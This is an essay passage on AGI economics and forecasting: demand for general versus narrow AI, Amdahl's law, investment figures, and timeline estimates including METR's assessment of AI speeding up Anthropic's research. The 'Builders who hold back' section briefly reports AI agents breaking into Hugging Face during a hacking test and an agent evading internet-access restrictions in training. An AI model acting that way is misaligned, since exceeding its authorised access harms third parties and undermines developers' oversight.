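The example is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone has tried to build an artificial cockroach, which would make no money. A failure might also come from its legs and sensors, which more computing power wouldn't improve. At about the same time, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that AI systems were already somewhere in the range of insect abilities, though he was very unsure. Hanson predicted that if someone named a task that insects could do and networks couldn't, a researcher would solve it a month later and the argument would continue.

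He also conceded that learning changes the argument. When people write programs by hand, extra computing power does little to help them find the right one. Machine learning uses computing power to search for the program, so a developer with far more of it than a brain uses might find a program that nobody knows how to write. Language models have since made this much more believable. The search still has to cover the right kind of program, and it needs data or rewards that favour the right skills.

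Of Cotra's anchors, the evolution anchor comes closest to including the computation needed to find the method, because evolution began without brains and ended with ours. But its 10⁴¹ FLOP counts only the computation done by animals' neurons. Anyone who wanted to repeat the process would also have to simulate a world with enough dangers and opportunities to give intelligent animals an advantage. A laboratory that used the same amount of computation to predict text would be running a different search, which might not find the same thing.

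## Would anyone pay for a machine with the full range of human skills?

A laboratory with enough computing power and the right method would still need money to build a machine with the full range of human skills. Some economists and engineers doubt that anyone would fund the last stage of development. Buyers may get most of what they want from cheaper, narrower systems, in which case developers might never recover the cost of adding the hardest human skills.

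The answer depends largely on whether the machine is human-like or human-level. A human-like machine thinks as we do and has our limits, so it forgets names and is slow at long division. A human-level machine does the same work to the same standard, by whatever means. Probably only people who want an artificial companion would pay extra for human limits. AGI only has to be human-level across the full range of cognitive skills, so weak demand for human-like machines would not prevent it.

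In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) uses a different category, "human-like", for machines that replicate what people can do. He avoids "human-level" because it suggests that intelligence lies on a single scale, although chimpanzees beat people at short-term memory. Some of his arguments therefore apply only to machines that copy people, and others to any machine that does people's work.

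### Why the last skills might not pay

The argument from weak demand has four steps.

1. Buyers want particular things done, such as translating a contract or spotting a faulty part.
2. For any one of these, a narrow system is cheaper to run and easier to test than a general one.
3. Where narrow systems fail, people already supply general intelligence at a known price.
4. So nobody will pay to give a machine the last and hardest human skills.

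A forum post, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, defends the second and third steps. Its author says that no competent data scientist uses a sophisticated model where a simple one would do. Engineers can write a list of tests for a program that does a few things, but writing one for a machine that is supposed to do anything is much harder. The author also thinks people have a comparative advantage in planning, so most firms should hire people and buy machines that complement them. The post includes one counterargument. The best search engine may earn a hundred times as much as the second best, and if AI works the same way, a small improvement in a model could be worth a very large sum.

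*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* goes further and predicts that people will prove they can build AGI and then not bother with it. It predicts that a thousand narrow networks would beat one AGI at any real business or military objective, given the same data and computing power, because the AGI would have to run an enormous network for every answer. This is plausible if the objective stays the same, but less so if it changes every month and somebody has to work out which of the thousand networks need replacing.

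The incentive to automate a task depends on how much employers pay people to do it. Suppose it costs $100 million to teach machines one new task. If employers pay people $300 million a year to do that task, automating it pays for itself in four months. If they pay only $12 million, it takes more than eight years, and the task may have changed by then. A great many tasks are this small, so companies could automate most hours of paid work without building a machine that matches people across the full range of skills.

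But this assumes that each task needs its own engineering. A machine that could learn a rare task from a week of instruction, as a new employee does, wouldn't need $100 million of engineering to do it. So demand for the last skills is weak mainly if engineers have to add them one at a time.

### Many services or one machine

The engineer Eric Drexler develops this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects developers to automate their own work until AI systems can design, train and test other AI systems on request. A hospital that wanted better schedules, for example, would order a scheduling service. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. The process that creates these services could supply any skill without any single service needing them all.

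Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a self-modifying system that develops its own abilities and pursues open-ended goals, which is narrower than AGI. He finds the practical incentives to build one "surprisingly weak". Companies and armies want results, and separate components are easier to test and replace than one opaque machine. Central development is also faster and cheaper. If a thousand self-driving cars send their experience to one team, the team collects it a thousand times as fast as a single car could, and the training cost is split across all the cars.

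None of this makes the full range of skills less attractive to buyers. Drexler writes that "comprehensive" in his phrase is effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI. One of his services coordinates the others behind a single interface. A customer who could ask that interface for any kind of cognitive work would have AGI in the usual sense, even if thousands of components were involved. Drexler also thinks somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to.

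Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose something similar with today's technology. They would train small language models, each on carefully chosen material from one field. Given a question about a new drug, a general-purpose "orchestrator" would send the legal part to one model and the biochemistry to another, then combine the answers. They expect this to use far less energy than one giant model because only the relevant models would run. They think such a system could approach the breadth of AGI and make a single general model unnecessary.

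The orchestrator's task is harder than this suggests. The drug might fail its trial because patients are embarrassed by a side effect and lie about taking it. That problem is neither legal nor biochemical, so the orchestrator would have to detect it without help from either specialist. The orchestrator may therefore need the general ability that Belova and colleagues want to do without.

*Position* has a mathematical argument for specialists, though it presents them as a path to AGI. It compares one model that learns from *N* examples with *K* specialists that divide the examples between them:

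error of the single model ≈ *N*^(−1/*D*)

error of each specialist ≈ (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*)

Here *D* is the number of dimensions in which the inputs to all the tasks vary, and *d* is the much smaller number for one task. If *D* is 100 and *d* is 10, the single model needs 10¹⁰⁰ examples to reduce its error to 0.1, and each specialist needs only 10¹⁰. But real language models learn many tasks from roughly 10¹³ tokens because they find structure in the data and use it across tasks, which the formula for the single model leaves out. The comparison also assumes that something sends each problem to the right specialist.

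### Cheaper clay pots

Brynjolfsson questions how valuable such a machine would be. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job in Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but still only clay pots, horse-drawn carts and terrible medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Brynjolfsson concludes that machines that help people do new things will be worth more than machines that replace people in work they already do.

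The example counts against machines with a fixed list of skills. But people invented the new goods, so a machine with the full range of human skills could invent some too. If most value comes from invention, a buyer should value the ability to invent above other skills, and it is among the hardest for a narrow system to provide.

Brynjolfsson calls his essay a warning about a trap because he believes researchers, managers and governments want too much automation. Labour is the biggest cost in almost every company's budget, and a manager who replaces a person with a machine at one task can easily measure the saving. American tax law also encourages automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without employees pays no payroll tax.

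He does think that automating a whole job is very difficult. In 2018, before large language models, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A radiologist, for example, has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. But the research concerns what machines could do rather than what employers would pay for, and an employer might still pay a great deal for a machine that could do all 27 of a radiologist's tasks.

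### When people are the slow part

As tools improve, the remaining human part of a job becomes more expensive relative to the rest. Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with several processors, shows by how much. If people do a fraction *h* of a job and tools do the rest *s* times faster than before, then

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a report takes ten hours and one of those hours needs a person.

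| Speed of the tools | Hours for the whole job | Speed-up | Person's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Instant | 1 | 10 | 100% |

Even perfect tools can't make the job more than ten times faster, because the person's hour remains. At the start, halving that hour would save only 5% of the total time, but once the tools are instant it would save half. Each improvement in narrow systems therefore gives employers a stronger reason to want a machine for the part those systems can't do. The best reply to the third step of the weak-demand argument is that people do already supply general intelligence, but they become the bottleneck as narrow systems improve.

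Amdahl's law may also explain some disappointing results. In Khaleej Times' *Why smaller AI models are gaining ground in enterprise software* (2026), Hyther Nizam, an executive at the software company Zoho, puts the productivity gain from AI across all of software development at about 20 to 30%. If AI did a fifth of the work instantly and didn't speed up the rest, the gain would be 25%. A gain of this size is what one would expect when people still do most of the job, though a sceptic can call it a poor return on a famous technology.

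The law measures time, though, and employers also care about money. The remaining hour of human work may be cheap, or customers may want a person to do it. Firms can also hire more people for the human part. Brynjolfsson points out that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. The pressure to automate is strongest where the human part is slow or scarce and nobody minds whether a person or a machine does it.

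### From tools to agents

Finance is an extreme case. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern considers a trading program that waits for a person to approve each trade. If the person accounts for half the delay, improving the program can at most double the trading speed, and a rival that doesn't wait for approval wins. Gwern uses such cases to argue that "tool" AIs, which only give advice, will lose to agents that act on it. People want a task done for them more than they want excellent advice on how to do it. For example, they would rather be driven somewhere than be given directions.

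The history of advanced chess, in which people and programs play as teams, fits this. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mainly chose between moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool, but in practice it has to learn when to hold back. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, before anyone there could work out what was wrong. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents,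 but expects the pressure to remain.

Developers have moved in the direction Gwern predicted. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes this to business sense and to what users want. But a program can be autonomous and narrow, as trading programs are. Gwern's argument points to AGI only for jobs whose steps need different skills. An agent that organises a conference has to negotiate with a hotel, read a contract, placate a speaker and notice that the date is a public holiday. If it lacks one of these skills, a person has to stay involved and, by Amdahl's law, that person's share of the work limits how much faster the job can be done.

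### Fifty systems or one

The second step of the weak-demand argument, that narrow systems are cheaper, depends on how many tasks a supplier wants to cover. Suppose a company needs systems for fifty tasks. Building each from scratch at $40 million would cost $2 billion. Training one general base model for $1 billion and adapting it to each task for $5 million would cost $1.25 billion. With ten tasks, separate systems would be cheaper, at $400 million against $1.05 billion. The base model is cheaper for 29 or more tasks.

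Running costs favor narrow systems. If the narrow systems cost 0.1 cents per use and the general model costs 2 cents, the general model's advantage of $750 million disappears after about 39 billion uses. A bank that checks billions of payments should therefore use a narrow system for that task and the general model for the thousands of tasks it does only occasionally.

These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever skills share enough of their development cost, as language models' skills partly do. Developers can also combine the two by training a small model on a large one's answers. The small model is cheap to run, but someone still has to pay for the large one.

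### What buyers choose

The market in late 2026 looks much like this. Many firms have capped their AI spending and now use software that sends each task to the cheapest suitable model, according to Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs*. Microsoft cut its employees' AI budgets in August. Apple reportedly lowered its daily limit per employee from $300 to $200 and plans to lower it to $100. Even a $100 limit would let an employee spend about $25,000 over a working year.

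A cheaper model can still have a broad range of skills. Andi Gutmans of Google told Business Standard that most of his customers don't need the company's larger Pro model because the cheaper Flash is so capable. Flash is also a general model, so buyers who choose it save money by using a smaller model and give up little breadth.

Even the specialised models mostly start as general ones. Fireworks AI, a company that adapts open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for clients such as Uber and Shopify, said in July 2026 that its annual revenue rate had passed $1 billion. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks co-founder Chenyu Zhao thinks most companies don't need expensive flagship models for everyday tasks. Fireworks recommends using powerful models for planning and unusual problems and cheaper ones for routine operations. In November, Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay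 $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, which helps companies train their own models. Zhao has an interest in this market, as Nizam and Gutmans have in theirs, but the purchases show that customers want adapted models.

TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI* argues that specialised AI will serve businesses best because they do specific things, and gives the example of a quarrying company, which extracts rock. But the company also bids for contracts, hires drivers and answers complaints, much as a retailer does. A general model can be sold to both for that work, which is one reason general models attract so much investment.

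Price competition is a more serious threat to AGI than specialisation. If cheap models take over routine work, the leading laboratories may earn too little from it to pay for the next, harder stage. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that the price war may hurt profit margins but is increasing demand. If the price halves and usage triples, revenue rises by 50%, but profit may still fall because the extra usage needs more chips.

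### Revenue, spending and slow adoption

Customers already pay a lot for general models. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. At the end of September, unnamed sources told Axios it was close to $70 billion, but this needs confirmation. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, so a fast-growing company hasn't yet taken in that much.

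These sums are hard to reconcile with the claim that simple models are enough for almost everyone, but they are weaker evidence of demand for the full range of human skills. Much of the money probably comes from programming, and a customer who uses a general model only to write code is buying one skill.

Spending is rising even faster than sceptics would expect. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to make about $725 billion in capital investments that year, up 77% from $410 billion. That is more than five times the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, even using the higher estimate for OpenAI. The four companies also use their data centres for advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing, so the comparison doesn't measure profit or loss on AI.

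Adoption is slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, using Census data, reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

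That 37% is the hardest figure to reconcile with optimism about demand. It counts firms without measuring how large the effects are, so the same firms could be gaining much more than before. Competition may also force firms to pass the gains on to customers. Still, after a year of much better models, one would expect more firms to notice a difference.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected a lag of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time. They distinguish four stages, in which a method is invented, products are built on it, people start using those products, and finally organisations and laws change. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Air traffic control in the United States still relies on technology from the middle of the last century,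 although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. According to Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, people use AI for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

People sometimes cite the paper "AI as Normal Technology" to argue against AGI, but its thesis is mainly about impact. The newsletter of the same name forecasts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to the thesis. Slow adoption matters for demand because it delays the income that would pay for further development. The newsletter also describes laboratories as turning from a race for AGI towards useful products. For example, OpenAI has sent engineers to work with John Deere and with farmers on advice about pesticides.

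### Are investors paying for AGI?

OpenAI's charter makes AGI the company's purpose, and Google DeepMind's leaders say they are working towards it too. A laboratory can want AGI even if its customers don't, and can use it in its own work. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher, which would need some of the hardest human skills. That system would pay for itself at OpenAI if it made the next model cheaper or better.

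Investors' motives are less clear. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. That is 20 times its annual revenue if the $70 billion figure is right, or 35 times if revenue is $40 billion. Fireworks, which doesn't claim to be building AGI, was valued at $17.5 billion, about 17 times its revenue. On the higher revenue figure, investors would be paying only slightly more per dollar of sales for the company that promises AGI. A fast-growing bundle of tools could justify either price. Paying for a data centre doesn't require much faith in AGI either, because the centre can run thousands of narrow models if AGI never arrives.

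The possible reward is large enough to attract even skeptical investors. Pay for human work makes up roughly half of the world's income, or more than $50 trillion a year. A company that captured 5% of this would take in $2.5 trillion a year, and a 10% chance of that is worth $250 billion a year on average. Competition would probably give most of the benefit to customers, which is a reason to expect lower profits but not fewer buyers.

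### Builders who hold back

Developers might also refuse to build a machine that people would gladly pay for, and this limit tends to grow as the systems become more capable. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

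A longer interruption followed after an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. According to Reuters, the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI probably gave up sales as a result.

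Dario Amodei called for a more general slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside each laboratory, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps need rivals to agree. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

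China's rules of July 2026 restrict AI services that interact with users in a human-like way. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents as the rules approached. A company can comply by making its product less like a person and still train a system that does a person's work.

So far the pauses have lasted weeks and probably have little effect on the date of AGI. Even if every leading laboratory stopped for one month in three, three years of work would take four and a half. A much longer delay would require competitors and governments to hold back together, and commercial pressure works against that. Semafor and Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September,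 Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". By November, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2 for 20% less than the previous version.

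## How likely is AGI, and by when?

Forecasters estimate the probability of AGI in three main ways. They can multiply the chances of overcoming each obstacle, look at how long similar efforts have taken, or extend recent trends. Their estimates range from under 1% by 2043 to roughly even odds before 2028. Differences in what they are forecasting explain only part of that gap.

### Multiplying the steps

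*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at about human cost or less. It lists ten things that must all happen and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
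| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
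| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Few of these figures look extreme, but the result is very sensitive to them because so many are multiplied together. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Someone who puts each step at 90% instead of 60% can get an answer more than fifty times as high.

The estimate also depends heavily on how AGI is defined. A machine could be AGI even if it had no robot body, was very expensive to run and existed in only one copy. Removing the steps on robots, running costs and mass production while keeping the other probabilities unchanged raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 9%.

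Critics on the forum where the essay appeared objected that the steps are correlated. If two steps each have a 50% chance, but success at the first raises the chance of the second to 90%, the chance of both is 45%, not 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had allowed for this. They gave chips and electricity a 46% chance on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed, and would otherwise have put it much lower.

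That answer is mathematically correct, but it is hard to judge what the world would be like after several unlikely successes. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and got about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived the first three stages was clearly much stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chance at the fourth was well above 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Similarly, a world with AGI algorithms and fast learning would probably have automated much of its chip design and robotics research as well.

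A chain also leaves out alternative routes. If each of ten steps has a 60% chance, the whole chain has a 0.6% chance. A second, independent way to achieve each step, also with a 60% chance, would raise each step to 84% and the chain to 17%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn physical skills fast enough, because practice in the real world is slow. In a comment on their essay, a critic suggested that AI could instead first learn to do research, which mostly happens on computers, and then use that ability to solve the problem of physical skills. One of the two admitted that he struggled to imagine an algorithm becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children, but accepted that the critic's route might work.

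Success at one step can also make up for weakness at another, as when very efficient algorithms make cheap chips less important. The critic found the 16% for running costs least believable, because it seemed to rest on an estimate of the brain's computing power that made artificial neurons look millions of times less efficient than real ones. Networks already matched human vision on many measurable tasks with far less computing power than that estimate implied. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and that they expected the first AGIs to be expensive and uneven. Raising the running-cost figure to 80% would multiply their overall estimate by five, to only 2%.

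Some of the steps look easier than they did in 2023. Spending on data centres has grown greatly, and GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need. But robots are still far from doing most physical work, and the pauses of 2026 show that it was reasonable to include derailment.

### Seventy years without success

The outside view ignores these details. Laplace's rule of succession works for years of research as well as for methods. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

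*P* = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research began in 1956, so *n* is 70. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%, and the chance by 2043 is 17/88, or about 19%.

The rule would have worked very badly at the start. With *n* at zero, it gives a 91% chance of success within ten years, which makes Herbert Simon's famous forecast look timid. In a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy corrected this by choosing a more plausible chance of success for the first year, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. If that chance is 1 in *N*, the formula becomes

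*P* = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson preferred something like 300, which gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten years.

Davidson also questioned whether to count in years, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and they have far more computing power. Suppose we count research instead of time, and the next ten years contain as much research as the previous seventy. Then *m* is 70 and the chance rises to 70/439, or 16%. Davidson combined several ways of counting and reached a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

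These figures are a useful starting point because they keep a forecaster from treating a single impressive demonstration as proof. But the formula leaves out what machines can do, which is the evidence that optimists and sceptics are arguing about. It gives the same answer whether the best machine of 2026 can prove new theorems or only do simple arithmetic.

### Hanson's century

Robin Hanson forecasts that AGI will take at least a century, and perhaps several. He also takes an outside view, but he tries to measure progress as well as time. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years. In 2012 he reported that a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

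Hanson also told AI Impacts that innovation usually comes through many small steps rather than one big discovery. Records of the best steam locomotives show mostly small improvements, and in every academic field the most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. If AGI depended on one big discovery, it could come at any time, and an average wait of 200 years would mean a chance of about half a percent every year. If AI progress is as smooth as other innovation, the arrival date should vary much less around the average, so an early surprise is very unlikely.

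Smooth progress can still be fast, though. The long wait comes entirely from the researchers' estimates and the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years. At the same speed, the other 95% takes 380 years, but if the speed doubles every ten years, it takes about 48. AI could therefore arrive this century even if it requires thousands of small innovations, as Hanson expects. His estimates also date from just before deep networks transformed the field, and a researcher in translation or mathematics would probably give a very different answer now.

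### Extending the trends

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. It published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group starts with a milestone called the automated coder, which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then chooses a measure that has grown steadily, guesses what level the milestone requires, and calculates when the trend will reach it.

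Its original measure was METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. If the horizon is *h* now, the milestone requires *H*, and the horizon doubles every *T* months, then

months to wait = *T* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

The 80% horizon reached about three hours in April 2026. If the milestone requires tasks that take a person three working years, or about 6,000 hours, and the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, the wait from April is 60 months. If one working year is enough and the horizon doubles every four months, the wait is about 38 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo made both changes that spring. His median, the date by which he thinks the milestone is as likely as not to be reached, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new date is earlier than the simple formula suggests because the group's full model allows the doublings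 to speed up.

The horizon required for an automated coder is largely a guess. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one because a new model impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend should accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and four doublings of that gain would make them nine times as fast. This measure is closer to what matters, but engineers are poor judges of their own speed.

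In November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates much earlier, mainly because of new evidence about how much AI already contributes to AI research. All its forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

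### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. On 5 November, METR published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing Anthropic employees.

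METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, though the 95% range for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase, it sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

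This number is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to employees' claims that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main conclusion.

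Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in looking productive, but METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

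The date of AGI depends most on whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Suppose AGI needs ten more years of progress at the old rate. At a steady 1.4 times that rate it would take about seven years, and at a steady 1.9 times about five. If the rate started at 1.9 times and doubled every year, it would take a little over two. The acceleration could also fade if good ideas became harder to find or if a shortage of chips delayed experiments. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this because its view had changed several times during the assessment.

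People also still direct most of the research. METR learned that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. The hardest part to automate may be judging which ideas are worth trying, which researchers call taste. In tests earlier in 2026, agents were much better at carrying out a plan than at choosing a good one.

Lifland and colleagues ran several extrapolations with the new evidence, and most put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these results depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The new evidence was also far from what the group's model had predicted. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times by November. The model may have been too cautious, or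 the true acceleration may be nearer the bottom of METR's range, where AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such extrapolations are already failing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how employees use AI. He finds that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there than on benchmarks. The length of real-world task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so METR's result and Naam's could both be right. A company's models may be improving twice as fast on well-defined tasks while their usefulness on ordinary projects grows slowly.

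### Forecasts side by side

AI Impacts surveyed thousands of published AI researchers in late 2023 and asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) sets out the institute's definition. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, includes a long conversation test and the assembly of a model car in its question about a first general AI system.

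| Source and date | What must arrive | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
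| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics | October 2032 | None |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with every human cognitive capability | Within two to three years | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| A sceptic on an online forum, October 2025 | AI that learns as efficiently as people and is as reliable, adaptable and creative | Under 0.1% within seven years | None |

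The expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%. Half of this falls by 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then and a later unconditional median. The panel's superforecasters gave a slightly earlier conditional date, 2047.

In November 2026, Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Hassabis, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. He was already naming 2028 around 2011, so he has not kept postponing his date as many others have. He usually uses "AGI" to mean what he calls minimal AGI, a system that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. This is a lower standard than Hassabis's.

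The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October without saying what would count, so, as Lee points out, nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly. The report had graded its ten predictions for the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

The forum sceptic was more than 95% confident that the true chance was below 0.1%, a limit that leaves too little room for mistaken reasoning. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and AGI would then have a 10% chance of arriving in time, this possibility alone adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall probability, five times the sceptic's limit. Very low and very high forecasts require both a strong argument and near-certainty that it is correct.

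### Who has been right so far?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions that had already failed. This is good evidence that people often predicted "about twenty years" when they didn't know.

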